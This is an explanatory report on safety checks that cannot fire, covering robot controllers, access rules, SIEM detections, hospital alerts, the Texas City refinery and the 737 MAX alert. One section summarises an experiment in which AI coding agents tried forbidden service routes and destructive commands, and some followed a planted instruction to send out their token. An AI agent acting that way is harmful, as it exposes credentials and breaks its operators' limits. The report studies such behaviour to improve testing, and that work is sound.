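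A missing combination therefore needs an explanation. The engineers may have overlooked a test, or the software may contain a condition it no longer needs. The condition may guard against something that should never happen, or an upstream stage may be removing the trigger. Aviation engineers are supposed to derive their tests from the software's requirements and then investigate any code those tests do not exercise. But they may test one module at a time and set its inputs directly. Full coverage in such tests shows that the module's logic works without showing that the aircraft's other systems can supply those inputs.

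### An obstacle check at the top of the stairs

When a system stops an injected hazard, testers still need to know which check stopped it. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that guides a four-legged robot that has a camera and a small robot car that doesn't. One model describes the camera's images, and software turns the description into a map of obstacles and safe floor. A language model then proposes what the robots should do.

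Before a robot moves, the software calculates everywhere it could be during the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for errors in its movement. The system approves the movement only if this region meets three conditions:

- it does not touch an obstacle or the safety margin around it;
- it lies entirely within the safe floor area;
- it does not overlap with the region that the other robot could reach.

In one scenario, the four-legged robot faced a stairwell. The system made 361 decisions in 12 seconds and blocked forward movement every time. The obstacle check never fired, because a stairwell is empty space with no object to detect. Only the safe-floor check stopped the robot. Dwedar and colleagues conclude that a system with only the obstacle check would have allowed forward movement in all 361 cycles.

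The obstacle check worked in another scenario, where a person walked into the robot's workspace. The first proposed path crossed the safety margin around them, so the system had to find another route. This shows that a person can trigger the check, although a staircase cannot. A tester who entered an imaginary box directly at the check would not discover the problem with stairs.

If the researchers had recorded only that the robot stopped, they could have credited both checks. Recording each check's result separately showed which one was responsible. The evidence is narrow, because the 361 decisions came from a few seconds in one place and successive camera images would have been very similar. The researchers also did not run the system without the safe-floor check, so they inferred what would have happened from the recorded results. Both checks also depend on the model that interprets the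 images. If it had labeled the stairs as safe floor, neither check would have fired.

### Attempts, blocks and crossings

Another experiment shows how a working gate can make a result meaningless. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a page of written rules keeps AI coding agents from doing things they shouldn't. Three agents worked on small programming tasks that included temptations. In one group of tasks, the approved route to a service rejected the agent's request, and the documentation described an old route marked "do not use". In another, the agent could find a powerful access token and a destructive command. In a third, the material contained a planted instruction to send the agent's token to a particular address.

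The service was a harmless imitation, and a gate in front of it blocked forbidden requests. Dhuri planned to test agents that had the rules and agents that had no file, each with and without the gate. Because of a script error, all of those runs had the gate. Only agents with a neutral file, which contained no relevant rules, ran without it.

Dhuri counted a crossing when the service's log showed that a forbidden action had succeeded. A blocked request never reached the service, so it could not appear in that log. The number of crossings behind the gate was therefore certain to be zero, whatever the agents tried and whichever file they had.

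The gate's own log recorded the attempts.

| Temptation | Gated runs with an attempt | Gated runs with a crossing | Ungated runs in which a request reached the service | Ungated runs with a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden route | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive command | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
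| Total | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 7 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The gate blocked 11 forbidden requests in five runs, which is evidence that it can receive such requests and stop them. The other 85 runs did not test it. The absence of crossings is also not evidence that the written rules worked. Agents attempted to cross in three runs without the rules and two with them, a difference too small to interpret.

Even without a gate, an attempt did not always lead to a crossing. In the three ungated runs in which an agent sent requests to the destructive route, the service itself refused them. Counting attempts and crossings separately avoids both exaggerating the damage and missing the attempts.

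One of the planted instructions was in a message from the service, and in six of the 90 gated runs the gate removed it before the agent could read it. Those agents faced no temptation, so their good behaviour is not evidence of how they would have responded to the instruction.

All five gated runs with an attempt involved the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The other two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, made no attempt in 60 gated runs. If Dhuri had tested only those two, the gate would never have had anything to block. An experimenter can test the gate itself by deliberately sending forbidden requests, but has to observe the agents to learn how often they send such requests on their own.

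The attempt rates with and without the gate are not directly comparable, because the agents had different files and the gate's refusal message revealed that a gate was there. One agent sent more requests after a refusal, for a total of seven in one run, while another might have given up.

### How often a gate should fire

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) is a specification for a gate, meaning software that approves or refuses AI agents' actions. Fernandez found that filtering upstream can leave a working gate with nothing to refuse, and proposes tracking how often the gate acts. This is useful for a gate that regularly has something to refuse. If a spam filter that normally blocks about 400 messages a day blocks none, its owner should look for a fault. The cause may be harmless, for example if another filter has started catching the same messages earlier.

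Not every gate should have to fire a minimum number of times. HSE's guidance on control systems defines a low-demand safety system as one that has to act no more than once a year. If a plant expects a dangerous rise in pressure once every ten years, a perfect trip would not fire in about 90% of years, and a target of one shutdown a year would make it look broken in those years.

The manager could meet the target by lowering the pressure limit until ordinary fluctuations shut the plant down. These shutdowns would cost money without making the trip better at detecting danger, and staff might start to ignore or disable it. Similarly, a gate can meet a target by firing only on harmless cases.

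Where hazards are rare, it makes more sense to set a minimum number of *tests*. As a rule of thumb, HSE suggests testing low-demand systems at intervals of about a tenth of the typical time between system failures or between demands, whichever is shorter. If the plant expects a demand every ten years and the trip fails less often than that, its engineers would test the trip about once a year.

The log should keep these tests separate from real events. Otherwise, twelve successful tests a year could look like twelve emergencies. For each test, the engineers can record whether the trigger reached the gate and whether the gate acted, so that if a test fails, they know whether to look upstream or at the gate itself.

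### Checks that nobody expects to fire

If engineers conclude that a gate's trigger is unreachable, they could delete the gate, which would simplify the system and stop anyone from relying on it. But their conclusion may be wrong, or a later change may make the trigger reachable. In the pharmacy, the gate cannot fire while the clean-up stage lowers every excessive dose. If a programmer later removes the dose-lowering feature, the gate can fire on overdoses only if nobody has deleted it.

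The developers of SQLite, a database program used in most mobile phones, keep such checks even though they test their software to the MC/DC standard. They mark a condition as ALWAYS if they believe it can never be false, and as NEVER if they believe it can never be true. These marks have different effects in different versions of the program:

- in the version that people normally use, the check runs as usual;
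- in a version for testing, the program stops if the belief turns out to be wrong;
- in the version that measures test coverage, a fixed value replaces the condition, so the check does not count as something the tests should have exercised.

SQLite's developers describe a conflict between MC/DC testing and *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of strange or damaged inputs. MC/DC discourages checks that no test can trigger, but without them a program is more likely to fail when a fuzzed input does something the developers thought impossible.

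Under their compromise, a safety gate that engineers believe is unreachable can also stay in the system, but neither its presence nor the fact that it never fires should count as evidence of safety. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) applies a similar principle to tests of AI agents. A result supports a safety claim only if the testers kept enough information to reconstruct the decision that the claim depends on. Otherwise, the verdict can be "insufficient evidence". By this standard, a report of zero blocked cases would also have to show what reached the gate.

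Someone has to maintain an inactive gate, and after years without firing, it may crash or block harmless cases when an upstream change finally triggers it. Testing the gate directly at its own input shows whether it would respond if the trigger became reachable. If it ever fires in normal use, the engineers should find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

This defence of inactive checks applies only if the hazard cannot occur or something else reliably stops it. It does not apply to the pharmacy's gate, because overdoses do occur there and the clean-up stage keeps the gate from detecting them without changing what the patient receives. The gate should check the dose that will appear on the label.

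## Audits and surveys of rules in use

Preparing a dangerous case to test one check takes time, and a large organisation may have thousands of rules. Researchers and security companies have therefore examined whole collections of rules and counted those that cannot take effect.

### Twelve prohibitions that covered nothing

Organisations use access-control rules to decide who may open, change or send each document. Some systems let a machine-learning model make some of these decisions, but refuse any request that matches a list of absolute prohibitions, whatever the model decides. Someone has to write that list from the organisation's policy, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, checked how well this works.

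Three Claude models wrote prohibitions from plain-language descriptions of five public policies, without access to the formal rules. Of the 113 clauses the models wrote, 12 (11%) covered no request. One of the study's two researchers had also written a set, in which every clause covered at least one request.

In the clearest case, a policy on electronic documents restricts "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data set are unregistered. Each of the three models translated the sentence faithfully into a clause, so the clauses applied to nobody.

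The audit's main check, for *soundness*, looked for the opposite mistake, a prohibition that refuses something the policy allows. The software went through every possible combination of person, document and action, and rejected any clause that covered even one permitted combination. The electronic-document policy has 600,000 combinations, of which it permits 32,961. Of the models' 109 clauses about explicit restrictions, 63 failed the check. But an empty clause passes vacuously, because it covers no requests at all. A writer who kept narrowing a rejected clause until it passed could end up with an empty one.

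Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati added a *non-vacuity* check, which requires each clause to cover at least one request. The same search performs both checks with no extra computation, and it took about a tenth of a second for 55 clauses on a 2014 laptop. A random sample would be much less reliable. If a clause covered 400 of the 600,000 combinations, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about half the time, and the clause would appear to cover no requests.

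An empty clause can be harmless or dangerous. The clause about registered private receivers applies to nothing while all 16 are unregistered, but it would take effect if one of them registered. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately wrote six clauses using the policies' informal names, such as "stock refill notifications" for what the system calls a "stockRefillRequest". All six passed the soundness check but covered nothing, even though the data set contains stock refill requests. A prohibition with this fault leaves the requests it should block to the model's judgement.

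The 11% figure comes from first drafts of rules that language models wrote and no organisation had put into use. It shows that careful readers of a policy can write empty rules without noticing, but it is not an estimate of the rate in working systems.

### Finding dead rules without running them

*Static analysis* examines rules without running the system that uses them. Cedar, a language for authorization policies, makes this fairly easy. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. Suppose a company wants to keep staff out of its payroll files before 6:00 and after 22:00, but a programmer writes a rule that forbids access if the hour is less than 6 *and* greater than 22. No hour meets both conditions, so the rule never applies and staff can open the files all night.

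Analysis software translates such a rule into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the rule is dead. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) write in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that Cedar's analysis can find conflicting rules, rules with no effect and policies that deny everything.

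The order of Cedar's rules makes no difference, so a permit rule cannot hide a forbid rule that comes after it. Many other systems, including most firewalls, read a list from the top and apply the first rule that matches. A bank might process payments with a list like this:

| Rule | Condition | Action | Can it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount under 1,000 | approve | yes |
| 2 | Amount from 1,000 to under 10,000, payee in the same country | approve | yes |
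| 3 | Amount under 500, payee abroad | review | no, rule 1 approves all of these |
| 4 | Amount under 10,000, payee in the same country, new device | review | no, rules 1 and 2 approve all of these |
| 5 | Amount over 50,000 and under 20,000 | block | no, the condition contradicts itself |
| 6 | Amount of 10,000 or more, account marked "frozen" | block | yes, according to the list |

To test rule *k*, the solver looks for a payment that meets its condition *c*ₖ and none of the conditions before it:

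*c*ₖ ∧ ¬*c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*c*ₖ₋₁

Here "∧" means "and" and "¬" means "not". The bank could repair rule 3 by moving it to the top. Rule 4 is harder to spot, because neither rule 1 nor rule 2 hides it alone. Software that compared rules only in pairs would miss it.

For rule 6, the solver easily finds an example, such as a payment of 20,000 from a frozen account. But suppose the bank's new account software marks these accounts "suspended" instead. No real payment now carries the word "frozen", so rule 6 never triggers, just like the three rules above it. The solver cannot detect this because it searches the payments that the rules allow for, and has no information about the payments customers actually make.

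A solver would have the same difficulty with the private receivers. If it were given only the information that a receiver may be registered or unregistered, it would report that the prohibition could apply. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that the clause was empty by checking it against the 16 receivers in the data.

Static analysis also needs an accurate description of the data. Millstone and colleagues note that Cedar's analysis relies on a schema, a list of the types of people, objects and actions, that matches how the software translates real requests. Their released prototype has no such schema and does not run the analysis. They add that the analysis cannot show whether the rules express what the organisation wants.

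The bank can partly fill this gap by counting how many of last month's payments met each rule's condition, including those an earlier rule had already handled. A count of zero for "frozen" could mean that no frozen account tried to pay anyone. To find out, someone would have to compare the count with the bank's list of frozen accounts.

### Security rules that never fire

Companies gather records of logins, file transfers and other events in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, where detection rules search them for signs of an attack. If a software update renames a field that a rule reads, the rule can stop raising alerts, like the clinic's check that looked for "allergy" when the form stored "allergies".

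CardinalOps, a security company, published the average share of rules that can never fire for each year from 2021 to 2025. The 2021 figure is in BetaNews' *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk*, and the 2022 figure is in Security Magazine. The 2023 and 2024 figures are in press releases, PR Newswire's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76% of All MITRE ATT&CK Techniques Used by Adversaries* and CardinalOps' *Enterprise SIEMs Cover Only 19% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques Used by Adversaries*. The 2025 figure is in BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques*.

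| Year | Rules that can never fire | Rules in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25% | – |
| 2022 | 15% | "thousands" |
| 2023 | 12% | about 4,000 |
| 2024 | 18% | more than 3,000 |
| 2025 | 13% | more than 13,000 |

The causes hardly changed over the five years. Data sources were set up wrongly or sent nothing, fields were missing, or the software failed to split a record into the right fields. Each of these faults occurs before the rule checks the data.

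The share falls, rises and falls again, so it shows no steady progress. If the 2024 rules were a random sample, the 18% would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and chance could not explain the changes. But many rules in one company rely on the same data source, and a single failure can disable all of them, so the real uncertainty is larger. The number of rules sampled also more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, and the mix of SIEM products changed.

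CardinalOps sells a product to fix the problem it measures. CybersecTools' *CardinalOps Threat-Informed Detection Engineering* says the product finds and diagnoses broken rules, and the company's chief executive used the 2025 results to argue for AI and automation. *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations* (Whiting, 2026) reported that Cribl, which sells software for processing security records, was buying the company in July 2026. This does not make the figures wrong, but CardinalOps chose both the sample and the definition of a broken rule.

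The 2023 report used data on how the systems were configured, according to eSecurity Planet's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. This method can find a rule whose input is missing, but it can't show whether an attack went undetected as a result. A missing input can also be harmless, for example when a rule detects attacks on mail servers and the company no longer has any.

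A 2026 figure from another vendor, Conifers, is much higher but covers more kinds of fault. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that Conifers assessed 14,652 detections among its customers and found that 47% of those in the average organisation "need attention". This total includes rules that can't fire because of faulty logic, missing data or a search in the wrong table, as well as duplicates and rules that fire so often that analysts ignore them. The 47% is therefore not a share of dead rules and does not continue the CardinalOps series. A dashboard that counts rules still shows all five kinds of faulty rule as deployed.

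Picus Security, which sells attack simulations, ran more than 338 million simulated attacks on working systems between January and June 2026. Organisations recorded 58% of the attacks but raised an alert for only 14% (*Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions*, 2026). At least three quarters of the recorded attacks therefore produced no alert.

These simulations work like end-to-end injection, so they can expose failures that inspecting the settings would miss. But the 14% is a share of attacks, so it is a poor guide to how many rules were dead. An attack may raise no alert because a rule is broken or too narrow, or because nobody wrote one.

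### Hospital alerts that went quiet

Hospitals, which have no product to sell, have studied the same problem. Their record systems give doctors automatic reminders, for instance to order a test or avoid a dangerous combination of drugs. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults in these reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many reminders each fault had added or removed by comparing the actual number with the number expected from the periods before and after the fault, allowing for weekends and long-term growth.

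| Alert | Effect of the fault | Duration | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | 9,774 alerts missing | November 2009 to February 2013 | A researcher was demonstrating the system |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers looked at graphs of past alerts |
| All reminders, after a software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | a few days | Many users complained at once |
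| Drugs against blood clots for heart patients | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

The two alerts that went quiet each stayed faulty for more than two years, while users reported both floods of extra alerts almost at once. A doctor who sees a reminder to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, as happened after the upgrade, knows that something is wrong, but has nothing to report when a reminder fails to appear.

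Amiodarone is a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wanted a thyroid test every year for patients taking it. The alert for this test identified the drug by its code in the record system. In November 2009, the code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and continued to trigger the alert. Patients who started after the change had the new code, so the alert could never fire for them.

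This fault was hard to see in the log. Because the alert applies only after a year on the drug, nothing changed during the first year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking amiodarone and new patients started. Over the whole period, the alert fired 23,519 times, about 71% of the expected number. A dashboard would have shown an alert that fired often and appeared to work, while an entire group of patients had no protection. Wright and colleagues found the fault when the alert failed to appear for test patients during the demonstration, and the hospital corrected it the next day.

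Researchers graphed all 201 active alerts and found that the lead-test reminder was not working for two-year-olds. Massachusetts requires regular lead tests for young children. Someone, apparently by accident, had added two conditions to the rule for two-year-olds, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking, without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never be true. The reminders for children aged one, three and four still worked.

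Somebody later removed the extra conditions, and the alert started again before the researchers knew it had stopped. The hospital's manual record of changes showed no edit to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. They suspect an employee meant to edit another rule. If so, the hospital would have tested that rule and had no reason to test this one.

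Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software, to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen said software upgrades had contributed, and the same number named changes to codes or data fields. When asked how they found the malfunctions, 24 mentioned reports from users, but only 9 mentioned continuing tests. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

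The survey went to a professional mailing list, so the 29 officers may not be typical. It also counted every kind of malfunction, including alerts that fired too often. Users discovered most malfunctions but seldom report a missing alert, so the officers probably knew about only some of the alerts that failed to fire.

### Three quiet alerts in Oregon

Brigham and Women's had built its own record system. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues repeated the exercise at an Oregon hospital that used Epic, a widely sold product (*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, 2017). They examined five years of history for 226 alerts and found 21 with patterns that looked wrong. Four of these were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and the researchers could not explain the other nine, partly because the software overwrote old versions of its rules.

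Three of the four malfunctions silenced an alert or nearly did so:

- An alert about enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, watched for a dummy entry in the drug list that sent doctors to the correct order form. Routine maintenance put the real drug in the list, doctors chose that instead, and the alert fell from 60 to 100 firings a month to fewer than 10.
- Staff switched off a reminder about flu vaccination after each winter and had to switch it on again by hand. The person responsible was on leave in two different years, so the reminder missed both seasons.
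- A reminder to record the height of cancer patients, which doctors need to calculate some doses of chemotherapy, applied to one department. That department was only a billing and scheduling unit in the software, and when the hospital discontinued it, the reminder stopped.

In the fourth case, an alert about heart drugs began to fire at least twice as often after an edit that should have made it fire less often. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four cases before the study.

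Kassakian and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which sets limits around an alert's usual weekly or monthly count and flags unusual departures. It worked for the 154 of the 226 alerts that had a stable history. Among these, it flagged 18 of the 19 that a person had picked out by eye, along with 44 that the person had considered normal. A hospital could run this every week with little effort, but someone would have to investigate many false leads.

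Both hospital studies looked mainly for changes in how often an alert fired. A rule whose condition was impossible from the start has no earlier activity to compare with. The Oregon study would also have left such a rule out, because its sample contained only alerts that had appeared to a user at some time.

### Eye drops and nasal sprays

Some faults silence an alert for so few patients that the change doesn't show up in a graph. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that arose because software ignored or misused a drug's route, which is how it enters the body. Route matters because the same drug can affect the whole body when taken as a tablet but hardly leave the eye when given as an eye drop.

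Three of the nine wrongly suppressed an alert. One hospital's software reminded doctors to offer a drug that helps people quit smoking to smokers who didn't already have one. Varenicline is one of these drugs, but it also comes as a nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software counted it as a smoking treatment and stopped showing the reminder for smokers who used it. At several hospitals, timolol eye drops for glaucoma suppressed a reminder to give heart patients a beta-blocker, because timolol is a beta-blocker. The third alert, for duplicate treatment, ignored pairs of drugs given by different routes. It therefore missed patients on both an oral and an injected anticoagulant, which is likely to be inappropriate.

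Four malfunctions caused false alerts. Doctors received advice to monitor drug levels in patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops, and heart rhythm warnings for patients using antibiotic eye drops. Creams and other local treatments set off alerts about duplicate steroids and anaesthetics. The remaining two malfunctions affected a tool that selected patients for a clinical trial and another that ranked patients for COVID-19 vaccination.

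Users' comments exposed three of the four unnecessary alerts, and one doctor wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" One of the researchers found the problem with the nasal spray after he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for it and checked his hospital's drug lists. The nine cases came from the researchers' own collection and were not a random sample, so three in nine can't be taken as a general rate. The cases do show how a new product can make a rule wrong for some patients even though nobody has edited the rule.

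A simple graph of how often the alerts fire would probably not reveal these faults, because most smokers do not use the spray and still trigger the reminder. The researchers recommend searching the drug lists behind each alert for drugs that appear both in a form that affects the whole body and in one that does not. They found that lists with both forms were often wrong.

### From 1% to 47%

The sources give very different shares of faulty rules, largely because they count different things.

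| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati | New prohibitions that match no request in the data | 12 of 113 (11%) |
| CardinalOps, 2021 to 2025 | Security rules that can never fire, mostly for lack of data | 12% to 25% |
| Conifers, in Help Net Security | Security rules with any of five faults, including noise and duplication | 47% |
| Wright and colleagues, 2016 | Alerts that stopped for some or all patients | 2 of 201 (1.0%) |
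| Kassakian and colleagues | Alerts that a fault silenced or nearly silenced | 3 of 226 (1.3%) |

The hospital figures are lower limits. If all nine unexplained patterns in Oregon were silent faults, the share would rise to 12 of 226, or 5.3%, and including alerts that had never worked would raise it further. But the hospital studies counted any fault that occurred over several years, while an inspection of a SIEM counts only rules that are broken at the time. The lead-test alert was silent for 850 days, a little under half of a five-year period, so an inspection on a random day in that period would have missed it more than half the time. Counting hospital faults the same way as SIEM faults would therefore widen the gap between hospitals and security teams.

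Part of the gap may be real. A SIEM collects records from many products, each of which can change its format, while a hospital alert usually reads one record system. Many hospital reminders also fire every day, so a sudden stop is visible in their logs, whereas a security rule for a rare attack can be broken for years without any change in its log. But the commercial interests and the different definitions could also explain much of the gap, and no source applied the same test in both fields.

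None of the studies measured the harm that followed. The audit of access rules had no records of real requests. CardinalOps counted rules but not the attacks they missed, and Picus counted only simulated attacks.

In the hospital studies, a missing alert did not necessarily mean a missed test. The lead-test reminder could appear several times during one visit, so the 176,708 missing alerts represent far fewer children. Doctors may also have ordered the test without a reminder, and they often ignore the reminders they get. *Where Does Responsibility Lie* (Prictor, 2022) cites research in which clinicians disabled or ignored between 49% and 96% of alerts.

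Prictor also describes a large Korean hospital that introduced software to stop excessive doses of high-risk drugs. Nine orders above the maximum still got past it. Staff then found and corrected a mistake in the program, after which no more such orders appeared. Prictor does not say whether any of the nine patients were harmed, and the one patient described as dying after a flawed alert is hypothetical.

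The Boston hospital's records might have allowed a better estimate. Researchers could compare the share of two-year-olds tested for lead during the 850 days with the share before and after, and use the three-year-olds, whose reminder kept working, to account for other changes. If testing fell only among two-year-olds, the drop would be a reasonable estimate of how many tests were missed because the alert did not fire. Researchers could then look for children whose lead poisoning doctors discovered late.

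## Case reports from plants, aircraft, insurance and software

The audits and surveys counted faulty rules but rarely traced the harm that followed. Investigators of a single failure can often trace that harm, because they can interview the people involved and reconstruct what each instrument showed and when.

### A tower that filled past its gauge

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower, a tall column that separates a mixture of liquids by heating it. They overfilled it with flammable liquid. The resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

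The tower was about 170 feet tall, but the transmitter that reported its liquid level to the control room covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The liquid normally stayed within that span. On the day of the accident, the liquid rose to 158 feet while the control room's display showed about 8 feet and falling.

The reading fell because the transmitter calculated the level from the liquid's upward push on a submerged cylinder. While the surface was somewhere along the cylinder, more liquid meant a stronger push. Once the liquid covered the cylinder, the push depended only on the liquid's density. The operators were heating the tower, which made the liquid less dense, so the push weakened and the display showed a falling level. If heating cut the density by a fifth, for example, a reading of 100% would drop to 80%, however much liquid stood above the cylinder.

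An unreachable trigger was only one of several reasons the control room lacked a useful warning. The first high-level alarm worked, sounding about ten hours before the explosion, when the liquid was still within the transmitter's span. The operators acknowledged it and left it on, since they often filled the tower above the alarm level during a restart. Because the alarm was already on, it could not give a new warning as the liquid rose another 150 feet.

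A second alarm used a separate switch slightly higher in the tower. The liquid reached this switch, but it was defective and the alarm never sounded. Proof tests can find ordinary faults of this kind.

The transmitter could not report a level above the top of its span. If BP had installed a third alarm that used the same transmitter and was set to sound at 20 feet, it would have stayed silent at 158 feet, even if its wiring and siren had worked perfectly.

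Flow measurements could also have revealed the problem. For roughly three hours, liquid flowed into the tower while almost none flowed out. The board's final report, published in 2007, criticised the control display for not making this imbalance clear. An alarm that compared the two flows could have gone off without any change to the level transmitter.

The tower also had three emergency relief valves, which opened at high pressure as intended and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, and the liquid shot out of the stack and ignited. The pressure needed to trigger the valves did reach them, but by opening they released flammable liquid near people. The CSB later urged the American Petroleum Institute to include overfilling among the hazards that engineers consider when designing relief systems, and the institute did so in 2014.

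According to the 2007 report, operators had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range in most restarts over the previous five years. Those restarts ended without a disaster and gave the operators little reason to distrust the practice. The explosion exposed the problem with the transmitter's range, and investigators then calculated how high the liquid had been.

The display could not show the danger because the gauge's span was too short, but other factors also contributed to the disaster. Some workers in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit for convenience. A better gauge might have prevented the overfilling, and placing the trailers farther away could have saved lives even if the tower still overflowed.

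### An alert that needed an optional dial

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors for its angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Either sensor can fail, so Boeing intended every aircraft to have an "AOA DISAGREE" alert that appears when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In its review of the aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) found that the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional dial that displays the angle of attack. Fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the first fatal crash had the dial.

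The US House Transportation Committee, whose majority staff published an investigation in 2020, traced the fault to a correction of another problem:

1. In November 2014, Boeing told Rockwell Collins, which wrote the display software, that the alert should not depend on the dial. A review in January had concluded the opposite.
2. In early 2015, Collins delivered versions in which the alert worked without the dial.
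3. In May 2015, Boeing reported that the alert could appear together with a flag meaning that a sensor had no valid reading. An alert based on an invalid reading is meaningless, so this was a real fault.
4. In July 2015, Collins changed the software so that it would show the alert only if the dial was also on the display. Boeing tested the change, found that it had solved the problem with the flag, and accepted it.

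The alert's condition had changed from "the sensors disagree" to "the sensors disagree and the dial is on the display". On an aircraft without the dial, the second part was always false, so the alert could not appear. Boeing's test confirmed that the alert no longer appeared when it shouldn't. To find the new fault, the testers would also have needed to feed two different angles into a display without the dial and check that the alert appeared.

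Boeing appears not to have noticed the fault for two years. It discovered the problem during routine tests in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the 737 MAX. Boeing concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe and postponed the correction to a software update planned for 2020. A Boeing representative authorized to approve such decisions agreed. Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and a manual it produced for Lion Air in August 2018 still described a working alert.

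On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing told the FAA about the alert only after the crash. Of the roughly 250 aircraft delivered by then, about 200 had an alert that could not appear. Boeing had known about the problem for more than a year without telling the people who relied on the alert.

One political party's staff wrote the committee's report, which criticizes Boeing severely. The report's account of how the fault arose is better supported, because it relies on records from Boeing and Collins, and the FAA describes the same dependence on the dial.

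Neither the committee nor the FAA shows that a working alert would have prevented the crash. A replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was off by 21 degrees, more than twice the difference needed for the alert, so the alert would probably have appeared. But the pilots on the aircraft's previous flight, the day before, already had warnings on the display that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall-warning device shook one pilot's controls throughout the flight. They landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot. The captain then reported a problem but did not mention the shaking, so the engineers had an incomplete description.

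The House Transportation Committee calls the missing alert one of three missed opportunities to find the faulty sensor before the crash, along with a test at the repair shop and a test when engineers installed the sensor. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of an alert made the crew less aware of the situation. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, and Boeing noted that it did not require pilots to take any specific action. These views are compatible because information can help pilots and mechanics even if an aircraft can fly safely without it.

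The more direct danger came from MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the aircraft's nose down. It originally relied on one sensor at a time, so one false reading could activate it repeatedly. The alert could warn the pilots that the sensors disagreed, but it could not stop MCAS. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing also made the alert work on every aircraft, with or without the dial.

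### Insurance that waited for a second country

An insurance contract can also act as a gate, releasing money only when an event meets stated conditions. In 2017, the World Bank arranged this kind of cover against epidemics in poorer countries. Investors bought $320 million of high-interest bonds, and other contracts added $105 million of cover. If an epidemic met the conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which the World Bank's facility would use to help affected countries.

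The contract set different conditions for different diseases. For Ebola, a payment required at least 250 confirmed deaths in eligible countries, including at least 20 in a second country. The epidemic also had to be growing, according to a measure defined in the contract.

The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 lasted almost two years and killed 2,287 people. It passed 250 deaths before the end of 2018. The bonds paid nothing because they required 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda, the only other country with confirmed cases, had only a handful. Based on the number of deaths alone, the outbreak would have qualified for $90 million, the amount set for 750 deaths. A separate part of the facility, which donors funded in cash, provided about $60 million.

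COVID-19 did meet the conditions, which for a coronavirus included 2,500 deaths, at least 20 deaths in a second country, a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak, and a test of growth. The company that did the calculation concluded that the outbreak had met them all on 31 March 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. The facility then released about $196 million.

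COVID-19 therefore showed that a coronavirus outbreak could meet the conditions of the bonds' trigger. A large Ebola epidemic could probably have met them too. The West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in three countries, so it easily exceeded the thresholds for deaths and spread. But the trigger was narrow and excluded a severe outbreak concentrated in one country.

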